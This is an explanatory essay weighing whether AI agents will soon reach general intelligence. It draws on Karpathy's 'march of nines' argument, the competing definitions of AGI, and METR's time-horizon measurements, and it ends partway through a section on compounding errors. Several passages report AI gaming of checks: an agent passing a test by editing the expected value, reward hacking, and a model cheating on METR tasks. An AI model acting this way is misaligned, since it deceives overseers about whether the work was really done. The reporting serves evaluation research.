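# Whether agentic AI is a short route to artificial general intelligence or a long systems-engineering effort

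## What agents and general intelligence mean, and what is in dispute

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools in a loop, reading each result before choosing the next action. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, although people disagree about exactly what qualifies. They also disagree about how far today's agents are from AGI. Some researchers and company leaders think agents already amount to AGI or soon will. Others expect it to take years of engineering before anyone can depend on an agent as they would on a colleague. A third group thinks language models lack something that only new research can supply.

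### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that continues text. In an example from *How coding agents work*, by the software developer Simon Willison, a model given the words "the cat sat on the" will almost certainly suggest "mat". Developers train the model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit an enormous body of writing. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed. The model is also stateless, meaning that it retains nothing between queries, so a chat program has to resend the whole earlier conversation with each new message.

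Reinforcement learning is a second kind of training, in which developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding puzzles, and adjust the weights to make whatever led to correct answers more likely. Models trained this way learn to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back and forth between approaches, according to Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's o1 brought the method to prominence in September 2024. The resulting "reasoning models" also do better when they produce more text before answering, an effect that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls inference-time scaling. The method works most directly where a program can check the answer, which is one reason agents advanced early in software.

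An agent also needs a scaffold, or harness, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, keeps its records, runs checks and determines when it stops. Suppose a program has a function that counts the days between two dates, and an automatic test fails because the function returns 9 instead of 10. The user types "fix the failing test". The scaffold combines this request with standing instructions, a description of the folder and a list of available tools, and sends it all to the model. The model can only produce output and cannot run anything itself, so it responds with a request to run the tests.

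The scaffold runs them, adds the error message to the record and queries the model again. The record now includes the 9 and the 10, and the model requests to open the file that contains the function. After the scaffold adds the code to the record, the model requests an edit to the line that leaves out the last day, and then another test run. If the edit has broken something else, the cycle continues. When the model's output contains no tool request, only a message such as "I corrected the day count", the scaffold returns control to the user. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The record can then outgrow the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle in one query, and the scaffold has to replace the record with a shorter one.

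The loop ends when the model stops calling tools, which doesn't guarantee that the job was done properly. An agent could also make the test pass by changing the expected value from 10 to 9. Willison says a simple scaffold takes a few dozen lines of code, but a good one is "a great deal more work". Much of the argument about agents is over how much more work a good scaffold takes, and whether better models will make that extra work unnecessary.

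### Two meanings of "agent"

For years "agent" had no settled meaning. Willison once collected 211 definitions from Twitter users and sorted them into 13 groups with help from a large language model (LLM). By September 2025 he had settled on one, in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." By this definition, any product with that structure is an agent, however well or badly it works.

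Karpathy was using a more demanding definition when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the "year of agents" would take about a decade. He meant an agent that is "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire". Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, observed that the apparent disagreement was largely about what "agent" meant. He agreed that a replacement for a human worker, able to learn on the job, was not coming in 2025, but noted that coding agents that ran tools in a loop already existed.

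Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, meet the first standard because they run tools in a loop, but they can still miss the second. Karpathy found them unhelpful on balance when he wrote nanochat, a project with an unusual structure, because they kept misreading his code as the more typical code found on the internet. He still rated them highly for boilerplate. He was judging the models of 2025, and later ones are much stronger. But the employee standard also includes things that a better model does not automatically bring, such as responsibility. Willison objects to the idea of agents as staff because a person can take responsibility for an action, whereas putting software on a performance improvement plan "makes no sense at all".

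### What counts as general intelligence

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper that few people noticed. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with it independently in the early 2000s as a name for systems that could handle many kinds of problem, when most machine learning programs handled only one. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) traces how the definitions have multiplied since. The main ones are economic, cognitive or learning-based.

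Economic definitions measure AGI by the work it does. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A later contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined it more crudely, as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. An agent that solves hard problems but needs constant supervision falls short on the economic view, because employers would still have to pay the supervisor.

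Cognitive definitions compare a system with a person, one ability at a time. In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers, including Legg, proposed that AGI should at least match the median adult in ten areas, including memory, attention and social cognition. *A Definition of AGI*, an earlier framework from a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, also uses ten areas but compares systems with a well-educated adult. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, scored 57% under that framework, with long-term memory as a critical weakness. Both groups found a "jagged" profile, far above most people in some areas and far below them in others. Under DeepMind's definition, one large gap is enough to disqualify a system, even if it excels in other areas.

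The machine learning researcher François Chollet judges a system's intelligence by how efficiently it learns new skills. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Its ARC-AGI-3 test places agents in unfamiliar games without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google has a much less demanding standard for AGI, because he separates how general a system is from how clever it is. He considers the first large language models general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. By that standard, which Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, AGI arrived years ago.

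### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At the launch briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" and said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to judge for themselves (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote without qualification on X that "AGI has arrived".

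Huang had made a similar claim in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion. Huang answered that AGI in this sense already existed. He added that the company need not keep its value, and that the chance of 100,000 agents building Nvidia was zero. In September he gave no definition of AGI. He also had a commercial interest in claiming that it had arrived. The Next Web, in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), pointed out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February and had supplied the chips used to train Astra. This interest is a reason to ask for evidence, but it does not make his claim false.

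*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a report by the AGI Society, a research association, found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. It then compared Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed over the decades. The results were uneven, with OpenAI reporting 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. Nobody had tested Astra directly on several of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

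Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age, in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), that he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to the criteria for AGI. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans, at what, and with what tools or memory. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus prefers a test he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, in which success at eight of ten very different tasks would count as strong evidence of generality.

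Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses the critics of moving the goalposts with this list, because several of the ten tasks look closer to superintelligence, meaning ability beyond any human's, than to ordinary human competence. The objection has some merit, since most people could not pass a test made of the best work of ten different professions. But even if some of the tasks are too demanding, that does not justify the lack of any standard in the September claims.

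Whether Astra counts as AGI depends on the definition. It easily meets Agüera y Arcas's standard. It also has a strong case under the learning-based standard, having scored between 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the scaffold. ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call it AGI because the games are closed and predictable in ways the world is not. Meeting the cognitive standard would require results across all ten faculties. Meeting the economic standard would require proof that Astra outperforms people at most paid work, and Axios noted at its launch that it remained to be seen how well it would handle advanced real-world tasks without critical errors.

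### Four questions inside one

"Is it AGI?" combines several questions that can have different answers for the same agent. One is about capability, which is what a system can do at least some of the time. Another is about reliability, which is how consistently and predictably it does those things, including when conditions change slightly. An agent that repairs nine out of ten failing tests has the capability, but a team that cannot tell which repair is bad has to inspect all ten. If inspection takes nearly as long as repair, the agent saves the team very little time.

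Even when a repair is correct, somebody still has to confirm that it suits the rest of the program, put it into use and answer for it if it fails. Learning is a separate issue. A new employee who hears on Monday that the company counts both the first and the last day of a booking will usually remember it on Friday, but a stateless model will have that fact only if the scaffold or a person wrote it down. Willison writes in *What is agentic engineering?* that language models do not learn from their mistakes, but coding agents can if people deliberately update the instructions and tools around them. The camps disagree about whether such notes amount to learning or only make up for its absence.

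### Three positions

Those who expect a short route think the remaining gaps will shrink as models improve. Brockman told Big Technology, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate over how far text models can go was settled: "it is going to go to AGI." He considers where a system stores its memories a detail, and thinks notes in a scratchpad have already gone further than anyone had reason to expect. He compares scaffolding to training wheels. OpenAI's staff had spent much of 2026 writing instructions to show their models how the company does things, and some of these, he said, now made Astra perform worse. This is an insider's account of one company's experience, but if better models need less support, the engineering work shrinks with every release.

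Those who expect a long engineering effort can accept nearly everything the optimists say about agents' capabilities. Karpathy uses coding agents and values them. His estimate of a decade is based on the number of separate shortcomings, in areas from computer use to memory, that developers would have to fix before an agent could hold down a job. On this view, agents can give impressive demonstrations long before they become dependable.

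The third camp doubts that this route leads to AGI. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that announcements of AGI mistake high benchmark scores for flexibility in the real world, and that statistical approximation differs from general intelligence. Marcus nonetheless describes language models as groundwork for a later technology, in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, focuses on how much a system must read to learn, and says a truly intelligent one would reason better than a person after reading far less.

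The boundary between the second and third camps is blurred. Karpathy's list of shortcomings includes continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience on the job without retraining by the developer, and nobody knows whether that requires engineering or a new discovery. If the short route is right, reliability should rise along with capability, and agents should need less scaffolding. If the engineers are right, agents should keep doing better in tests than in jobs, and the gap should close slowly, one field at a time. The third view implies that agents will keep failing in situations that differ enough from their training, however well they score elsewhere. Astra's results on unfamiliar games count against a strong version of that claim, but unlike most jobs, those games have fixed rules and a definite end.

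## The argument that dependable agents will take a decade

Karpathy made the best-known case for a long engineering effort in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He had led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, and he drew on that experience for much of what he said about agents. He argued that agents lacked several abilities an employee needs, and that people in AI habitually predicted agents too soon. He also thought that a demonstration is much easier to build than a product, because each further gain in reliability takes as much work as the one before.

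The interview prompted the question in the title of Roytburg's *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (2025). But Karpathy told Patel that he was optimistic and that the problems were tractable. He objected to timelines he considered too short, and he suspected that fundraising was behind many of them.

### The abilities agents lacked

When Patel asked what would take a decade, Karpathy answered that companies did not use agents as employees because "they just don't work". He said the agents were not intelligent enough, handled too few kinds of input besides text, could not operate a computer as a person does, and forgot what people told them.

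Karpathy's most detailed evidence came from nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every stage of building a small version of ChatGPT. Training ran on eight processors, which each calculated corrections to the model's weights and then had to combine them. Programmers normally use a ready-made component for this. Karpathy had written his own, and the coding models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. They also added error handling he didn't want and called outdated functions. The models were useful in other parts of the project, such as rewriting one component in Rust, a language he was still learning. They could help there because he had a Python version he fully understood and tests to check the new one.

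This is direct evidence from an expert doing real work, but it comes from one unusual project and the models of autumn 2025. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that he had also seen models repeatedly make the same mistake because it matched their predictions. He guessed that Karpathy's standards were very high and his problems unusually hard for a model.

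Knowing which abilities agents lack is not enough to determine how long it will take to supply them, and Karpathy's ten-year figure is an expert's guess. When Patel pressed him on why the answer was a decade and not one year or fifty, Karpathy said he was relying on his own intuition, formed over about 15 years of watching predictions succeed or fail, and that when he averaged it out, "it just feels like a decade to me".

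### Predictions that came too early

Karpathy bases his guess of a decade partly on one of his own projects. Around 2013, researchers began training agents to play Atari games, and OpenAI also concentrated on games in its early years. Karpathy doubted that games would lead to AGI and worked instead on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. It failed because an agent that presses keys and clicks mostly at random almost never earns the rewards it needs to learn. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, which can already interpret some of what is on the page. Karpathy concluded that he and others had tried to build the complete agent before they had the parts.

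He also mentioned Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would lose their jobs to AI. Computer vision became very good at reading images, but the number of radiologists grew, because the job also involves dealing with patients and many other tasks.

These examples show that experts have been too early, but not how often, because Karpathy picked them from memory and did not count the predictions that turned out right or too cautious. On the web agent, Mowshowitz agreed that researchers had pursued agents too soon, but added that once the groundwork is in place, new capabilities tend to arrive quickly and with little extra work. If language models were the missing groundwork, the earlier failures are weak evidence about the next ten years.

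### The march of nines

Karpathy attributes the long wait between demonstration and product to what he calls a "march of nines". Each nine of reliability is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so a system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine and a system that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three. He claims that every nine takes the same amount of work, so reaching a failure rate of *f* takes log₁₀(1/*f*) times the work of one nine. The table shows what this implies for a job that requires five nines.

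| Success rate | Nines | Failures in 100,000 tasks | Share of the work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10,000 | 20% |
| 99% | 2 | 1,000 | 40% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 100 | 60% |
| 99.99% | 4 | 10 | 80% |
| 99.999% | 5 | 1 | 100% |

Each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. A system that succeeds 90% of the time therefore has four fifths of the work left if the job requires 99.999%, or three quarters if it requires 99.99%, even though its success rate makes it look nearly finished. Progress also becomes harder to see. Over 100,000 tasks, going from 90% to 99% removes 9,000 failures, while going from 99.99% to 99.999% removes nine.

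Karpathy recalled that in about five years at Tesla his team got through "maybe three nines or two nines", though he didn't know the exact number. That is one nine every 20 to 30 months. At the same pace, an agent that starts at 90% would reach 99.99% in five to seven and a half years, and 99.999% in roughly seven to ten. The upper end matches his estimate of a decade, but he did not derive the estimate this way, and his recollection is too loose for this calculation to confirm it.

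He offered no measurements for the claim that each nine takes the same amount of work, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If each nine took twice as much work as the one before, a system at 90% would have done only 3% of the work for five nines. If each took half as much, it would already have done just over half. Later nines may take more work because rare failures tend to have separate causes and engineers may wait a long time to see one, but better tools or a better underlying model can remove many kinds of failure at once. Equal work per nine is a reasonable rule of thumb from one large project, but nobody has shown that it holds for agents.

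The number of nines needed also varies by job. An agent that drafts emails for someone to read before sending needs far fewer than one that makes payments. The number also depends on how large a task is being measured. Patel said that human drivers make a mistake about once every 400,000 miles, which works out at 5.6 nines per mile but 4.6 per ten-mile trip. Agents are likewise less reliable on longer jobs, because there are more places to go wrong.

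### Self-driving as a precedent

In about 2014, Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in a self-driving car from the project that is now Waymo. The drive was perfect, and he thought the product was nearly ready. Carnegie Mellon University already had a truck that drove itself on roads in 1986.

One perfect drive is weak evidence that a car is reliable. A car that fails on one trip in ten completes the other nine without a fault, so someone who takes a single trip can hardly tell it from a car that fails on one in 10,000. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, engineers would need to see about 30,000 trips in a row without a failure. This is a good reason for Karpathy's rule of being unimpressed by demonstrations, whether the demonstration is a ride in a car or a video of an agent.

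By October 2025, Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver, but Karpathy said that self-driving was still nowhere near finished. He said that Waymo had very few cars, that they were not yet economical, and that more people were helping them remotely than passengers might expect. He also said he did not know the specifics of Waymo's system.

Waymo's own safety analyses have nonetheless found that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. A driving system with 80% fewer such crashes than human drivers would be about 0.7 of a nine ahead of them.

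Waymo's cars have also had the kind of failure Karpathy called "pockets of behavior that need patching". Several drove past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing, though the law requires drivers to wait. Federal regulators opened an investigation, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled its software to correct the behavior.

Waymo's history supports Karpathy on the gap between demonstration and product, because more than a decade after his perfect ride the cars still met situations they couldn't handle. It also suggests that a technology doesn't become dependable all at once. Karpathy will consider self-driving finished when people no longer need a driver's license, but Waymo became useful to many passengers long before that by limiting where its cars go and keeping staff available to help. Karpathy expects something similar in offices. In a call center, for example, he imagined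 AI taking 80% of the volume while human workers handled the rest and each supervised about five AIs.

### What carries over to software

Patel objected to the comparison. He argued that self-driving engineers had spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, such as understanding a person who waves traffic down the road, and that language models already have much of this. Moving an agent into a new profession might therefore be more like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy agreed that language models have a more general intelligence than a driving system, but thought they were still too fallible and had too many gaps for anyone to rely on them in unfamiliar work.

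Karpathy readily accepted Patel's point that a robotaxi company has to buy every car it adds, whereas starting another session of an agent costs little. He said that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world", and he expected agents to spread faster than cars for that reason.

Software also allows people to catch and undo mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes to a program and gets 100 wrong, and automatic tests catch 90 of the bad ones. If the agent redoes those 90, only about ten faulty changes get through. This cuts the share of faulty changes from 10% to about 1%, adding one nine of reliability without any improvement in the model. If one of the remaining ten causes trouble, the team can often restore the previous version, whereas a car cannot undo a collision. Agents are therefore worth using on software at levels of reliability that would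 be unacceptable on a road. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu writes that agents do things that would get a human fired immediately, and that the response is to start a thousand more agents.

The advantage depends on tests that detect the mistake and on damage that people can repair. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), his account of an April 2026 talk, Karpathy describes a mistake that ordinary tests could easily miss. He had built MenuGen, an app that turns a photo of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes. Customers signed in with a Google account and bought credits through the payment company Stripe. The agent matched purchases to customers by email address, so anyone who used different addresses for Google and Stripe might not receive the credits they had paid for. A test that used the same address for both would pass. Somebody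 had to understand the business well enough to see that each customer needed a permanent ID.

Some software errors also cannot be reversed. Karpathy told Patel that a mistake in code that real users depend on could leak the Social Security numbers of millions of people. He thought the potential harm was "almost unbounded", and that software was in some ways a harder problem than driving, because driving is one task and software engineering involves a huge variety of them. Patel added that because agents produce code constantly, a catastrophic mistake made only once in seven years' worth of human work would happen in much less than seven calendar years.

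The comparison with driving therefore applies best to agents that handle private data, money or critical systems, and least to prototypes and personal tools. Much professional work falls somewhere in between. Laws, insurance and public reactions may also slow the adoption of agents, however well they perform. Karpathy mentioned people who disable a Waymo by putting a traffic cone on it, and he expected agents to meet similar resistance.

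### Whether the pace will stay the same

Karpathy had another reason to expect gradual progress. He once rebuilt a neural network that Yann LeCun had designed in 1989 to recognize handwritten digits. He quickly halved its error rate by applying algorithms developed over the following 33 years. To reduce it further, he needed ten times as much training data, longer training and more computation. He concluded that data, hardware, software and algorithms all have to improve together and that none of them accounts for most of the progress. He expected the next ten years to bring roughly as much change as the last ten.

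Mowshowitz suspected that this was the fundamental disagreement. He wrote that a decade "seems like an eternity" for the abilities Karpathy listed, though less unreasonable if Karpathy meant full AGI. He did not accept that every ingredient has to improve at once, because developers can make up for a weakness in one by putting more into the others. As a thought experiment, he proposed keeping one ingredient as it was for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and applying modern methods and budgets to everything else. More importantly, he thought progress was speeding up, with far more money going into AI and AI beginning to help with the research. He found it "rather crazy" to expect the decade after 2025 to resemble the one before.

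The march of nines can be consistent with this objection, but the ten-year estimate may not be. Karpathy claims that each nine takes the same amount of work, but the amount of work developers do in a year can grow. At the slower of his two rates for Tesla, two nines in five years, four more nines would take ten years. If the work done each year doubled annually, they would take less than three and a half years.

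Nobody knows whether the work on reliability is growing that fast, or how much of the money going into AI pays for it. Mowshowitz also did not demonstrate his claim that many of the gaps looked quickly solvable if someone put in the work. He accepted part of Karpathy's case, calling the nanochat experience relevant evidence for longer timelines and agreeing that 2025 was too early to be the year of agents, though he suggested 2026 instead. In November 2026, he wrote in *AI #195* that AI capable of all remote work might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed down.

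### Karpathy's change of view

Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within three months of the interview. In January 2026 he wrote on X that in November he had written about 80% of his code himself and left 20% to agents, and that by December the proportions had reversed. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* quotes him as saying that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December. In a February post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though he added that there were "a number of asterisks".

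*OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) reports that by March, Andrej Karpathy had hardly typed a line of code since December. He had also put an agent in charge of the lights, heating, security and pool at his home. Fortune (2026) also reported that month on autoresearch, his project in which an agent repeatedly tries to improve a piece of code. He imagined swarms of agents working together to tune AI models, and said that getting there was "just engineering" and would work.

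Other programmers were making the same change. Addy Osmani's *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding* cites a poll of 5,000 developers, 44% of whom wrote less than a tenth of their code by hand. Osmani had experienced this change on new side projects, but found large existing programs very different, especially when a team worked on them.

Karpathy's view changed less than The Decoder suggested when it called the change a complete reversal. He was already using agents every day in October, and in January he still advised people with important code to watch them "like a hawk". The mistakes had become harder to spot. He now saw agents make a wrong assumption and build on it without checking, or write 1,000 lines where 100 would do, rather than make syntax errors.

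His comparison of agents to interns shows how much his view had changed. In October he told Patel that "you're not going to hire this thing as an intern". At an event held by the investment firm Sequoia on April 20, 2026, he said that "right now the agents are like interns", and that people still had to supply the judgment and oversight. He published a transcript of the talk that a language model had cleaned up and he had read through. He also said in the talk that, however often he asked, models could not do what he wanted for microGPT, his project to reduce the code for training a language model to its simplest possible form.

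In the April talk he attributed this unevenness to how developers train the models. Models improve fastest, he said, on tasks that a program can check and that AI companies consider valuable enough to train for. The same model could reorganize a program of 100,000 lines and then advise him to walk to a car wash 50 meters away, even though he needed to bring the car. If he is right, adding a nine of reliability should take less work for code that comes with good tests than for a decision about how a business should treat its customers. He did not regard the boundary between these kinds of work as permanent, and thought that almost any task could be made checkable to some extent.

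None of these statements gives a new date for an agent that could replace an employee. Karpathy withdrew his claim that coding agents don't work, but not his estimate of a decade. The sudden improvement in December is evidence against the sense of slow, even progress on which he based the estimate. It is weaker evidence about the march of nines, because Karpathy was describing how much he trusted the agents, not measuring how often they failed.

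Karpathy was still independent when he made these remarks. On May 19, 2026, he announced that he was joining Anthropic. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), he would help start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires its core knowledge and abilities. Since then he has worked for a company that sells agents, which may affect what he says about them.

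## How long a task agents can finish, and how success falls with length

Karpathy judged agents by how much he trusted them, while METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure how often they succeed. It reports an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. Horizons have doubled every few months for years, which is one of the main reasons for expecting a short route to AGI. But success falls as tasks get longer, and the shape of that decline determines how much each doubling helps someone who needs an agent to be right nearly every time.

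### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people on its tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of experience, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid them extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours.

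METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took when they completed it successfully. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took while checking the task.

Next, METR gives the model a scaffold, adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks, and then runs the agent six times on every task in a separate test set, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A program scores each run. Reviewers then look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended.

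Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. It uses the logarithm of the length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same distance as going from eight to 16. The curve is logistic, meaning that it starts near 100% for very short tasks, falls most steeply in the middle and levels off near zero. In terms of human time *t*, it is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

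where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes 80%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes, according to METR's data file, as cited in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The curve through those two points has a β of about 0.77. On that curve, the agent would succeed on 77% of one-hour tasks and 37% of ten-hour tasks.

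A horizon of 4.9 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals another problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

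### How fast the horizon has grown

The 50% horizon was about two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025). Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every 207 days, or seven months, and their 80% horizon every 204 days.

In January 2026, METR enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives doubling times for the old and new suites:

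| Models released | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 2019 figure for version 1.1 relies on old estimates for the three earliest models. If the horizon doubles every 196 days, it grows about 3.6-fold in a year. With a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months), it grows about sevenfold, and with 89 days, about 17-fold.

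The growth rate depends partly on which tasks METR includes. Moving to the new suite lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the rise between them steeper. METR considers the new suite better overall but acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks of about two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The early versions of GPT-4 had horizons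 of about 3.5 minutes in version 1.1 of METR's estimates, so part of the fast growth since 2023 was over this easier range, though the growth from one hour to many hours was not.

Errors in the human times matter more for the horizons than for the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertain human times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not rule out that stronger professionals had worked on the harder tasks. If they had, METR would have understated the length of those tasks, and the doubling time could change too.

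### Why the measurements stop at about 16 hours

The table shows the most recent horizons in METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column is the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon.

| Model and release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
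| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and would say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. The confidence interval, which Metavert also reports, runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

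To find the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent can do and enough that it can't. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so each accounts for 20 percentage points of the success rate in that range. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

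Cotra, who works at METR, gives two reasons in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) for not taking METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. The estimate's confidence interval at the time ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Also, an agent near the upper limit of METR's task suite may be far better than its predecessor without METR being able to tell by how much.

Cheating makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some of the tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left out those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Metavert also cites a May METR report in which reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to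 be illegitimate.

On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon grew by 1.2 doublings in the five months from Mythos Preview in April to Astra in September, or one doubling about every four months. The figures for the two models come from different sets of tasks, so they show only that the newer result is in line with the trend.

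The update also included work that a program cannot score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a task in which models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The growth in the time horizon for checkable tasks therefore may not extend to tasks that require judgment, although models have improved at those too.

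### How small errors compound

The simplest explanation for why agents fail more often at longer tasks is that longer tasks give them more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the agent's chance of completing the task is *p*ⁿ.

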